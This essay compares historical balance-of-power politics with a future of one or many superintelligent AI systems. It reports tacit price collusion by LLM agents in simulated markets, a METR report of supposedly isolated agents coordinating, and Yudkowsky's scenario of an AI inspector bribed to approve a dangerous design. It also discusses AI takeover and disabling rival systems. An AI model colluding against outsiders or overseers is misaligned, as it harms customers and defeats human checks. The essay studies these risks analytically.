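Vietnam escaped foreign rule by making the occupier's losses outweigh the gains, and Defense Priorities observes that Afghanistan did the same. Resistance restrains a hegemon in this way only if the hegemon expects to lose more than it would gain. Suppose that taking a province is worth 10 to a hegemon, that serious resistance would inflict losses of 30, and that the hegemon puts the chance of such resistance at one half. Its expected loss is 15, so it leaves the province alone.

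The weak party can lose this protection even if its own behaviour stays the same. If a new government values the province at 20, it will invade, because 20 is more than the expected cost of 15. To deter it again, the weak party and its friends would have to convince it that the chance of resistance was above two thirds. A hegemon may also underestimate that chance. If it still values the province at 10 but thinks resistance only 25 per cent likely, it expects a cost of 7.5 and invades. The resistance may then defeat it, but only after the war has badly damaged the country that resists.

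American leaders made this kind of mistake in Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney said days before the invasion that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators. The insurgency that followed made the United States much less willing to occupy other countries, but well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence.

### Hostile states without a protector

Under hegemony, the states in most danger are those that refuse to accept it. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011–12) explains why having only one superpower may be especially dangerous for them. Most states accommodate the superpower because they would lose too much by resisting. A few resist, often because the superpower has allied with their regional enemies, so they gain little from the existing order. If there were several great powers, such a state could look for a sponsor. With only one, it has to protect itself, and nuclear weapons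 are the surest way. The superpower wants to stop it from getting them, since a nuclear-armed state is almost impossible to coerce. Giving in would leave the weak state exposed, so it may prefer to risk holding out, which gives the superpower a reason for preventive war.

Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, blamed his country's defeat in 1991 on the loss of Soviet support. "We don't have a patron anymore," he said, and he thought none of it would have happened if Iraq had still had the Soviets. Serbia did have a friend, Russia, when NATO bombed it in 1999 over its repression in Kosovo. Serbia stalled, hoping Russia would press NATO to stop, but Russia eventually pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

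Monteiro supports his argument with the Correlates of War list of wars between states. The United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years from 1990 to 2011. He compares periods by great-power years, counting one for each great power in each year. The last column below instead gives the number of wars in his table per calendar year for each period.

| Period | Leading powers | Share of great-power years at war | Wars involving a great power, per calendar year |
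|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 33 ÷ 130 = 0.25 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3 ÷ 44 = 0.07 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 4 ÷ 22 = 0.18 |

The years with one superpower were by far the most warlike by Monteiro's measure, which is an average per great power. But a weak state faces all the great powers at once, and there were about six for most of the multipolar period. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power were somewhat more frequent in that period than under one superpower. The Cold War was the most peaceful period by both measures, though the list covers only wars between states and so leaves out most of the coups and civil wars that the superpowers sponsored.

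The 59 per cent figure also depends heavily on one sequence of events. Eleven of the thirteen years of war were consecutive and followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the United States fought in Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory. His mechanism is more convincing than his percentages, and later events fit it fairly well. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapon. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and no American president has attacked it since.

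A superpower that stayed at home would not solve the problem either. Monteiro expects that if it stopped policing other regions, states there would fight one another more often. His *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that nuclear weapons could make American dominance last, but that frequent wars come with it. If so, a hegemon can mistreat hostile weak states for decades without suffering the ruin that Schroeder predicted.

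### Did a rival restrain the hegemon or provoke it?

Waltz and Monteiro both imply that a second great power would make a hegemon behave better. Four interventions, three of them from the Cold War, test this claim.

| Intervention | What the weak state had done | The outside rival |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1954 (United States) | Redistributed unused land, including an American company's, and bought Czechoslovak arms | The Soviet Union gave little help |
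| Hungary, 1956 (Soviet Union) | Ended one-party rule, then declared itself neutral | The United States signalled that it would not fight |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 (Soviet Union) | Ended censorship but stayed in the Soviet alliance | The United States protested |
| Iraq, 2003 (United States) | Obstructed weapons inspectors for years | None could protect Iraq |

Rivalry with the Soviet Union was much of the reason the United States overthrew Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, in 1954. Árbenz had legalised the communist party and took advice from its leaders, and Washington feared a Soviet foothold. The United States had stopped selling Guatemala weapons, so Árbenz bought some from Czechoslovakia, and their arrival in May 1954 seemed to confirm the fear. The next month a few hundred exiles armed by the CIA crossed the border. The Guatemalan army would not fight them, and Árbenz resigned.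 The charter of the Organization of American States, which the United States had signed in 1948, forbade any state to intervene in another's affairs for any reason, but it did not prevent the intervention. This is a serious problem for theories that trace restraint to democracy or institutions, because the United States was a democracy both when it overthrew Árbenz and when it later withdrew its forces from France at France's request.

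On 30 October 1956, Soviet leaders agreed to negotiate the withdrawal of their troops from Hungary, but the next day they decided to invade. The notes of their meeting record Nikita Khrushchev's concern that leaving would encourage the Americans, the British and the French. Britain and France had just attacked Egypt, and he did not want to lose Hungary as well. The decision came before Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, declared neutrality and left the Soviet alliance on 1 November. The invasion killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 fled.

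The Czechoslovak leader Alexander Dubček tried to avoid Nagy's fate by promising to remain a loyal ally. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded anyway in August 1968, because Soviet leaders regarded an uncensored press and a weakened communist party as dangers in themselves. Romania refused to take part and publicly denounced the invasion, but its party kept strict control at home, and the Soviet Union did not invade it. Obedience protects a weak state only if it knows what the hegemon requires, and those requirements can change.

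In all three Cold War cases, the rival gave the hegemon a reason to intervene and could not or would not stop it. Iraq shows that a hegemon can find reasons to intervene without a rival. Rivalry did protect some weak states close to a superpower. Yugoslavia, which had a large army and a coast that Western ships could reach, broke with Stalin in 1948, accepted Western arms and money, and kept its independence. Cuba had Soviet support, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade it in return for the removal of Soviet missiles, though this followed a crisis that could have destroyed the island. Guatemala had neither a committed protector nor an army that would fight for its government.

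### Panama, Venezuela and Greenland

American policy towards smaller states in 2025 and early 2026 shows how a change in a hegemon's aims affects these restraints. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump declined to rule out military or economic pressure to obtain the Panama Canal and Greenland. In its National Security Strategy, published that December, the White House promised to restore American pre-eminence in the Western Hemisphere and to keep outside rivals from controlling vital assets there.

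In early 2025 the United States was threatening to take back the Panama Canal, which it had handed over in 1999 under a 1977 treaty. Panama has had no army since the American invasion of 1989. In February, after a visit from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, President José Raúl Mulino announced that Panama would leave the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure lending programme. In April his government agreed to let American troops train at Panamanian bases. Mulino publicly denied an American claim that he had agreed to let United States government ships through free. Panama kept the canal, but it made concessions to the state that was threatening to take it.

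Chong (2003), in *Revisiting Responses To Power Preponderance*, expected this sort of behaviour. He argued that weak states seldom balance against a single superpower, since it "may take a great number of Lesothos to balance the United States". Instead, they try to draw close to it, which he called bonding, or to restrain it through institutions, which he called binding. He thought states well integrated in the world system would prefer binding. Denmark, which has sovereignty over Greenland, had spent decades both bonding and binding.

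Venezuela had defied the United States, and on 3 January 2026 American forces struck targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said that the United States would run the country for the time being, and spoke at length about its oil. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Maduro the previous May, and a Chinese envoy had met him only hours before the raid. Both governments condemned the raid but did nothing to help him. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico also condemned it, while Argentina's president welcomed it. Published tallies from the 2024 election indicated that Maduro had lost, so many Venezuelans were glad to see him go. But the United States left his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge and dealt with her over oil, so those voters still did not get the government they had chosen.

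Within days Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, and his press secretary said that using the military was always an option. Denmark had been a loyal ally. A 1951 treaty already gave the United States wide military rights on the island, and more than forty Danish soldiers had died in the Afghan war, which the United States had asked its allies to join. On 6 January the leaders of Denmark and six other European states declared that only Denmark and Greenland could decide Greenland's future. Several allies then sent small numbers of troops there. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries. The tariffs would start at 10 per cent, rise to 25 per cent in June, and remain until the countries agreed to a sale.

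The European Union prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament suspended work on a trade agreement with the United States. American share prices fell by about 2 per cent on 20 January. That day, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together because great powers would otherwise dictate to each of them separately. On 21 January Trump told the same meeting that he would not use force. After talking to NATO's secretary general, he dropped his tariffs and announced the outline of an agreement on Arctic security.

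Trump did not say that European retaliation or falling markets had changed his mind, and the outline agreement may have given him enough of what he wanted. Several Republicans in Congress had also objected to threatening an ally. Still, he made demands on Denmark and Venezuela in the same month, and Denmark had friends who could hurt the American economy, while Venezuela's were far away and had little to gain by trying. NATO's treaty has no procedure for an attack by its strongest member, so the alliance could not have defended Greenland in the usual way, but it probably helped by giving other governments a reason to treat Denmark's problem as their own.

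Past obedience, shared values and signed treaties did not prevent the threats to Panama and Denmark, because these restrain a hegemon only as long as it values the relationship. The prospect of losses can restrain it even after that, if others can impose those losses and the hegemon believes they will. Few weak states can do this alone. Denmark could call on a trading bloc of some 450 million people, so its best protection against the hegemon was a degree of balance of power within the hegemon's own alliance.

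## Would a balance among many AI systems protect people?

Denmark resisted the United States, a much stronger ally, with the help of friends who could hurt the American economy. Some people in AI safety hope humanity could find similar help among AI systems. They expect some future systems to be far stronger than people, which would make humanity as a whole the weak party. They think people would be safer if several of these systems held one another in check than if one dominated.

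### The case for many systems

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people might be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They call the question of which will shape the future the polarity problem. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. They ask the reader to imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning on humanity's side. If one system defeats all the others, there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them are aligned and can use their share of power on people's behalf. Unaligned systems might also accept people as coalition partners, as large states have accepted small ones. The philosophers call their judgement tentative, because people could also die as bystanders in long wars between AI systems.

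Their argument holds only if the aligned systems are strong enough to matter and hard for the others to eliminate, and if one system's alignment is largely independent of another's. If all developers use the same seriously flawed training method, possibly none of the systems will be aligned, however many there are.

Another argument for having many systems is that people might decide a contest between two superintelligences, even if they could never defeat one themselves. If the two are almost equally strong, people's help could determine which one wins, so each has a reason to treat them well. This assumes that people have something useful to contribute and that the two systems would rather fight than settle.

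A third argument relies on coalitions among the AI systems. Suppose the leading system could beat any one rival but not several at once. The rivals can see that it will overpower them all if it keeps growing, so they combine against it early, as players of a strategy game often gang up on whoever is winning. This is Waltz's theory with AI systems in place of states. The argument assumes that the systems become powerful at about the same time and that a small lead does not grow too fast for the others to respond. Such a coalition would prevent one system from dominating, but its members might not care about people.

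If no AI system can take over, a badly aligned one need not be fatal. Other systems could contain it, and developers could learn from the failure before building the next one. This works only if enough of the other systems are well aligned and attacking is not much easier than defending.

### Would the balance form in time?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled whether a leading AI system could disable its rivals before they were ready. In their model, the leader succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Suppose a rival lags by 50 days and needs 10 more to prepare its defence. An attack that takes 30 days to prepare succeeds, because the defence won't be ready until day 60. If the rival lagged by only 15 days, its defence would be ready after 25 days, and the same attack would fail.

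Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model gives the leading AI system a large advantage. In one of their illustrations, rivals probably lag by months and an attack probably takes days, and the chance that only one system remains is at least 92 per cent. Having more systems makes this outcome less likely. An attacker then has to defeat every rival, and if it does not know whether it is ahead, it has to allow for another system striking while it prepares. Both considerations make defence more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour measures that make a failed attack more damaging to the attacker and leave each system less certain of its rivals' strength. They are less confident about encouraging more AI projects, because that would also make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems at all.

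Lags between AI developers currently appear short. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes in the capability lead from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. But the lead changed among developers, whose models are not independent powers with their own territory and armies. Frequent changes also do not show what would happen if AI systems began to do most of the work of improving AI, since a seven-week lead might then matter much more.

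A balance of power that forms late can be useless to the weak. The coalition that defeated Napoleon came too late for Venice. A coalition of AI systems that took as long to form might save its own members after people had already lost everything that mattered to them.

### Could people tip a contest between AI systems?

Small states are seldom strong enough to decide a contest between great powers, and people might be far weaker relative to two superintelligences than Luxembourg is relative to France and Germany. The history of small states therefore gives little support to the idea that people could decide a contest between superintelligences by joining one side.

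The idea that weak parties can bargain with something other than strength has more support. Weak states have bargained with access to their ports, airfields and mountain passes. People own and have legal authority over the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI systems depend on. A system that needed these things might offer people a lot in return for access, or for keeping a rival out.

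People could have some leverage even if the AI systems settled their disputes peacefully. Suppose two equally strong systems dispute resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40 from a fight and does better by splitting the resources equally and taking 50. Now suppose human help would raise one side's chance of winning to 55 per cent. That side would expect 44 from a fight and its rival 36. If they settle and share equally the 20 they save, the side with human help gets 54 and the other gets 46. Human support is therefore worth up to 8 to each system, which is the difference between having it and the rival having it, even though nobody fights and people take no part in the talks.

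The value of people's support depends entirely on how much they can change the odds. If they could raise one side's chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, their support would be worth 0.16. They would also need a way to collect what a system had promised them, because it would have less use for their support after the settlement. And the two systems could avoid bidding against each other by agreeing to divide what people own, as Poland's neighbours agreed to divide Poland.

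### Would AI systems bargain without people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in an essay on its website that people could not take part in deals between superintelligences. He thinks such systems could work out which promises the others would keep by reasoning about one another's code, and that people could not do this reliably. He concludes that twenty superintelligences with different aims would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

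Yudkowsky considers a plan to have one AI check another's work. An AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the design. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it approves the design. The people who set the two AIs against each other are then no safer than if they had relied on one.

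Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the opposite, that AI systems would not avoid conflict by bargaining. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight when a deal could spare both sides the losses of war. He answered in part that each side has reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength, and that neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AI systems. A weaker system would have no reason to make concessions to the leader, because the leader could accept them and attack anyway.

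The disagreement is largely about whether one AI could verify another's promises. Yudkowsky himself stresses that nobody knows what goes on inside today's models, and an AI might find a rival just as hard to understand. A system that opened itself to inspection might also expose its weaknesses. But two systems that could not understand each other might still build a third that both understood, and have it enforce their agreement. In a variant of Yudkowsky's example, the designer's plans contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the inspector.

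The assumption that AI systems cannot bargain also weakens the hope that they would accept people as partners, because people have little reason to rely on a system's offer of protection if no system can be trusted to keep a promise. Systems that can make reliable promises can also make them to one another. Fear of a common enemy can hold a coalition together without trust, as it did for the Greek cities in Hume's account, but those cities changed sides soon after they won.

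Still, a bargain among AI systems would be bad for people only if none of the strong parties valued them. An aligned system with a tenth of the total strength might secure roughly a tenth of the resources for people in a peaceful division, but could lose everything in a war. Saxony survived Prussia's victory in 1866 because Austria insisted on it, while Prussia annexed Hanover, which had no such advocate. Yudkowsky expects people to have no advocate because he thinks present methods are nowhere near good enough to align a superintelligence. If he is right, adding more systems does little to help, but if he is wrong and some of them are aligned, a bargain could be the best outcome available to people in a world of many systems.

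### Do rival AI models collude?

Nobody can yet test how superintelligences would treat one another, but economists have tested whether existing AI models cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. They put the models in charge of competing firms in a simulated market and tell them to maximise profit. If the firms keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion, their customers pay more. The customers are then in roughly the position Yudkowsky predicts for people, harmed by an arrangement they have no part in.

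In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four sellers run by models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The sellers could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Lee ran each combination twenty times for 200 rounds. Collusion was measured by an index that is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they match a monopoly's.

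| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average index of the same models in unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The table omits the three pairs that included GPT, because their prices rarely settled. GPT's index can also be misleading. When GPT ran all four firms, its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying and profits fell, so lower profits did not mean lower prices.

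Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Collusion averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the unmixed ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini opened with high prices, and pairing it with Claude or DeepSeek seemed to produce more collusion than those models showed in unmixed markets. The market with all four models gave the most encouraging result, with an average price of 1.41, close to the competitive price of 1.33 and far below the monopoly price of 2.05. But the probability that chance alone would produce so large a drop in collusion was 1.7 per cent before Lee corrected for having tested seven mixtures, and 11.7 per cent afterwards, so this result needs repeating.

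Lee also reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of AI models, acting as firms, chose how much of each of two products to sell. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but a mechanism that enforced the rule from outside did.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found collusion easier to disrupt. Two copies of a DeepSeek model, instructed to plan for the long run, raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one seller planned only for the short run, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about past prices. Three long-run sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one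 made almost no difference, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

These results suggest that differences in aims and information disrupt collusion more than differences in size do. Adding sellers prevents collusion less reliably than Keppo and colleagues' figures suggest, since Lee found that four copies of Claude captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. The models colluded without reading one another's code or exchanging messages, so cooperation against outsiders evidently does not require the advanced reasoning that Yudkowsky describes.

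But keeping a price high is much simpler than dividing the world. These models had one narrow task and could not destroy one another. Lee also used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so more capable models might behave differently.

Developers cannot assume that separating AI agents will keep them from cooperating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated during a security incident. Those agents all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about how rival developers' systems would treat each other.

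### Competition can harm people without a war

People could lose out among many AI systems even if no system attacked or conspired against them. A system that spends resources on people has less left to expand with. Suppose two systems start equally strong. One reinvests everything it produces and grows by 20 per cent each period. The other spends a tenth of its output on people and grows by 18 per cent. After 50 periods, the generous system's share of their combined strength has fallen from 50 per cent to 30, and after 100 periods to 16. Developers might also build more of the less generous systems if they notice that those systems do better.

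A patient system could avoid this by reinvesting everything now and helping people later, but people would have to survive the wait, and the system would have to keep its purpose through many changes to itself. Competition can also help people while they have money to spend, since a company that sells AI services has to offer something its customers want. This protection is likely to weaken if AI systems come to earn most of the income and trade mainly with one another.

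If two systems each had to spend a tenth of their output on people, both would grow by 18 per cent and neither would fall behind. But each would gain by breaking the rule while the other kept it, so someone would have to enforce it. The systems might do this jointly, as in a concert of powers, or one might be strong enough to do it alone. Rivalry alone would not produce the rule, just as it did not save Germany's church territories and free cities in 1803.

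### How AI systems differ from states

A state that grows richer than its neighbours usually needs years to turn its wealth into a larger army. An AI system can run more copies of itself as soon as it gets more computers, and each copy has all the skills of the original. Its rivals may therefore have much less time to form a coalition than European states had against Louis XIV or Napoleon.

Copying also makes it hard to count the powers in a system. A thousand companies may each use their own copy of one model, and if the copies have the same aims, they could act together. Three apparent powers of strength 5 might then be a single power of strength 15. Models from different developers may also have more in common than they appear to, because developers train them on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods. If the models share a flaw, they may all fail in the same situation,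 leaving none to contain the others. States such as France and Russia have also imitated one another, but they never shared a hidden flaw of this kind.

The most important difference may be that conquerors have usually wanted people as well as land, because people farm, pay taxes and serve in armies. People can also make a country hard to rule by resisting, as the Afghans and the Vietnamese did. AI systems still need people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines. If robots and other AI systems could do all this, people would lose the leverage that comes from being useful, and refusing to cooperate would do little to hinder the systems.

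Rivalry among AI systems might protect things that people depend on without protecting the people. Britain defended Belgium to keep other powers away from its coast, and the Belgians benefited because they lived there. Guarding a power station against rivals would not give an AI system a reason to keep supplying electricity to the nearby town.

### Could states do the balancing instead?

Governments could also use the balance of power to prevent anybody from building a dominant AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the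 position of the leading AI powers.

This kind of balance does not require any AI to care about people, because rival states have their own reasons to stop a dangerous project. They would be threatened by the resulting AI whether or not its makers kept control of it. The balancers would be governments, which still depend on their people's work and taxes, so this balance resembles historical ones much more closely than a balance among superintelligences would.

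It also brings back familiar problems. Rivals have to discover a project before it succeeds, and a government that wrongly suspects one may attack a harmless data centre and start a war. Vattel wanted states to wait for an injury before fighting a rising power, but a state that waited for a superintelligence to injure it might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to be open about their data centres, build them far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to a threat.

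The great powers could also agree to share the technology and its benefits among themselves. A small state that could not sabotage their projects would have no say in such an agreement, just as Persia had no say when Britain and Russia divided it into spheres of influence in 1907.

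## Would one aligned AI protect people better?

If there were many AI systems, they could harm people by fighting one another or by making peace at people's expense. A single system would do neither, and if it were aligned, it would use its strength for people's benefit. Some people in AI safety therefore think humanity's best protection is one aligned AI that nobody can challenge.

### The case for a singleton

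In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. An AI singleton could run everything, or it could stay almost invisible and enforce only a few background conditions, such as a ban on attacks. An AI that ran everything would be an empire by Schroeder's test of who has the last word. One that enforced only a few conditions would be closer to a hegemon, because people would mostly govern themselves.

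Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. For example, two rivals may both want to end an arms race when neither can safely stop first, and a singleton could make them both stop. It could also prevent a wasteful race to seize resources in space, and keep competition from favouring whoever cares least about others.

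Kindleberger's argument for a single stabiliser has the same structure, but a self-interested hegemon provides stability only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. An AI aligned with everyone would count everyone's benefit as a gain, so it would provide stability even if it received none of the benefit itself. It would also have no reason to charge people more than the stability cost to provide.

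Historical hegemons were strong enough to protect the weak but often had little wish to, and they usually accepted restraints only while it suited them. Alignment would make goodwill part of an AI's design. This would matter most if people had nothing left to bargain with, because an aligned AI would protect them without needing their labour, land or support.

All of this assumes developers can build such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if AI systems began designing their successors without human researchers, at full speed and with today's safeguards, people would probably lose control of the result.

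### Aligned to whom, and for how long?

Calling an AI aligned doesn't specify whom it serves. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. The project would have to choose a constitution for the AI to follow. The most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say wherever the constitution was unclear or needed changing. If a private company built the AI, the chief executive might have the final say instead. An AI that obeyed one executive perfectly would be aligned in an engineer's sense, but it could leave everyone else at that person's mercy.

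Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving AI systems two duties modelled on existing law: loyalty to the person they work for, and reasonable care to avoid harming the public. An AI with both duties would refuse an order to attack outsiders. But someone still has to write and interpret the law, and a person who controlled a singleton could probably rewrite it.

The AI would also have to stay aligned. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming misaligned, perhaps because it builds a successor with slightly different aims. The chance that it stays aligned for a century is then about 37 per cent (0.99^100). If the yearly risk is one in a thousand, the chance is about 90 per cent. Unlike states under a failing hegemon, which can hope for a new protector, people under a singleton would have no one else to turn to.

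People would be safer if they could correct the AI. If an AI had an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and people could find and repair half of all serious flaws in time, their chance of safety would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. But a misaligned AI would have good reason to hide its flaws and resist repair, and anyone able to correct an AI could also change its aims for the worse. Making the AI impossible to alter would prevent such changes, but it would also prevent people from fixing mistakes.

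### One AI or five?

Suppose that every AI has a 0.8 probability of being aligned with people in general, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the true one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that with a single AI, the probability that people are safe is roughly the probability that the AI is aligned. With five, people's safety depends on what one AI can do to the others and on whether all five have the same flaws.

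| Arrangement | Chance that people are safe |
|---|---|
| One AI | 0.80 |
| Five independent AIs, where one misaligned AI can ruin everything | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
| Five independent AIs, where the majority prevails | 0.94 |
| Five independent AIs, where one aligned AI can defend everyone | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 |
| Five AIs that share all their flaws | 0.80 |

If attack has a large enough advantage, people are safe only if all five AIs are aligned, and the chance of that is about one in three. If defence has the advantage, people are unsafe only if all five are misaligned, and the chance of that is about three in ten thousand. Adding more AIs would therefore make people less safe when attack has the advantage and safer when defence does.

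If the AIs share all their flaws, either all five are aligned or none is, so people are as safe as with one. AIs from different developers probably share some flaws but not others. Suppose the five are equally likely to share all their flaws or to be independent. People are then safe with a probability of about 0.56 if attack has the advantage and 0.90 if defence does. Shared flaws therefore bring both results closer to that of a single AI, which weakens the arguments both for and against having many.

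Nobody knows in advance whether attack or defence will have the advantage. If we ignore the table's middle case, majority rule, five independent AIs are safer than one only if the chance that attack has the advantage is below about 30 per cent. The threshold is this low because five AIs would lose much more safety if attack had the advantage (0.33 instead of 0.80) than they would gain if defence did (0.9997 instead of 0.80).

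The 30 per cent threshold holds only if the single AI is exactly as likely to be aligned as each of the five. A single project with no competitors close behind could spend longer on testing. If that raised the AI's chance of being aligned to 0.9, five AIs would be better only if the probability of an attacker's advantage was below about 15 per cent. But developers might rush to become the only project. If haste reduced the single AI's chance of being aligned to 0.6, the threshold would rise to about 59 per cent. So how a single AI comes about may matter as much as whether people want one.

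In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, so five independent AIs would include at least one aligned system 41 per cent of the time. If a single aligned AI can defend everyone, having five is much safer than having one. If the majority prevails, people are safe less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under a single AI. In this example, having many AIs helps only if an aligned minority can protect people against the rest.

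### Is attack easier than defence?

Attack seems easier than defense in some important fields. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an engineered disease can spread before anyone develops a cure. Power grids and water systems often run on old software that operators can't easily update, so defenders must close every hole to keep out an attacker who needs only one. Frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is more resilient.

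Defence may become easier as both sides spend more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an attacker and a defender who each search a computer system for weaknesses. If each can find only one, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all of them, leaving the attacker little to use. Advanced AI might give defenders those resources. But this reasoning applies to software, and repairing every weakness in a network would not make people resistant to a new disease.

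If attack is easy, one aligned AI protects people only if it can stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Strength alone would not guarantee this. The AI would also need to know what happens in every large data centre, and perhaps in every biology laboratory, and have the power to intervene. The case for one AI is therefore strongest when it would have to watch people most closely.

### Errors without a rival

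Bostrom himself sets out the main objection to a singleton. If it turns bad, a whole civilisation does, because "all the eggs are in one basket". A state can also turn bad, but a world of many states has several ways to limit the damage. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can learn from better-governed neighbours. Hungarians could flee in 1956 because Austria and other countries were outside Soviet control, but people would have nowhere to flee from a singleton that controlled everything within reach.

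An AI that developers aligned almost correctly might harm people without wanting to. It might keep everybody healthy and fed while forbidding something that makes their lives worth living. If there were several AIs, people could see that life was better under another one, but under a single AI they might have no comparison to make, and it might treat their complaints as a problem to manage.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies and let them try different ways of living. This variety would help the AI discover mistakes in matters it already let people decide, but it would help much less with a mistake in the AI's own aims, because those same aims would determine which societies it allowed.

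### Capture by the people in charge

An AI can also work exactly as intended and still leave most people unsafe if a few people control it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence could quickly automate nearly all of the economy and build its own army. If this happened, the people in charge would need only the AI to obey them.

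Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to gain such power, because its own government could see what was happening and take over the project. That would prevent a corporate dictatorship but give the AI to whoever ran the government. Other countries could then threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until they got access to the AI. If they succeeded, several parties would hold power again, so the best protection against capture might be to prevent a singleton from forming.

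Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers a smaller step in the same direction, merging all Western efforts to build AGI. It tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this judgement is very uncertain. A merged project would still have rivals outside the West, so the objection to a true singleton should be stronger.

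### Permanent values and moral diversity

Hegemons decline, and some weak states outlast their conquerors, but Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other technologies let it prevent any internal challenge. The moral views of whoever set its aims could then last as long as civilisation. If people in the eighteenth century had fixed their values this way, they might have preserved slavery, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it.

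Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* is about how many people should hold power after AI has transformed the world. In one of its models, one person in 10,000 is a "bodhisattva", who after careful thought wants to use distant space for the best purposes. Another person in 10,000 is a "rival", who wants the same resources for something incompatible. Everybody else cares mainly about what happens closer to home, so the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant resources cheaply and divide them. The value of the future equals the share of those resources that the bodhisattvas get. The averages below follow from these assumptions.

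| Number of people who hold power | Average share of the possible value achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A single ruler is very unlikely to be a bodhisattva, but among 100,000 holders of power there is almost certainly at least one. Beyond that, adding more people makes little difference because rivals increase at the same rate.

In another model, everybody has a private goal but also cares a little about some shared good. If each person values a unit of the shared good one thousandth as much as a unit of their private goal, at least a thousand people must pool their resources for the bargain to benefit each of them. A sole ruler would spend everything on their private goal. Forethought also worries that such a ruler would hear only from yes-men. Even ten to a hundred powerful people might reflect better on their values if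 they had to argue with equals who disagreed.

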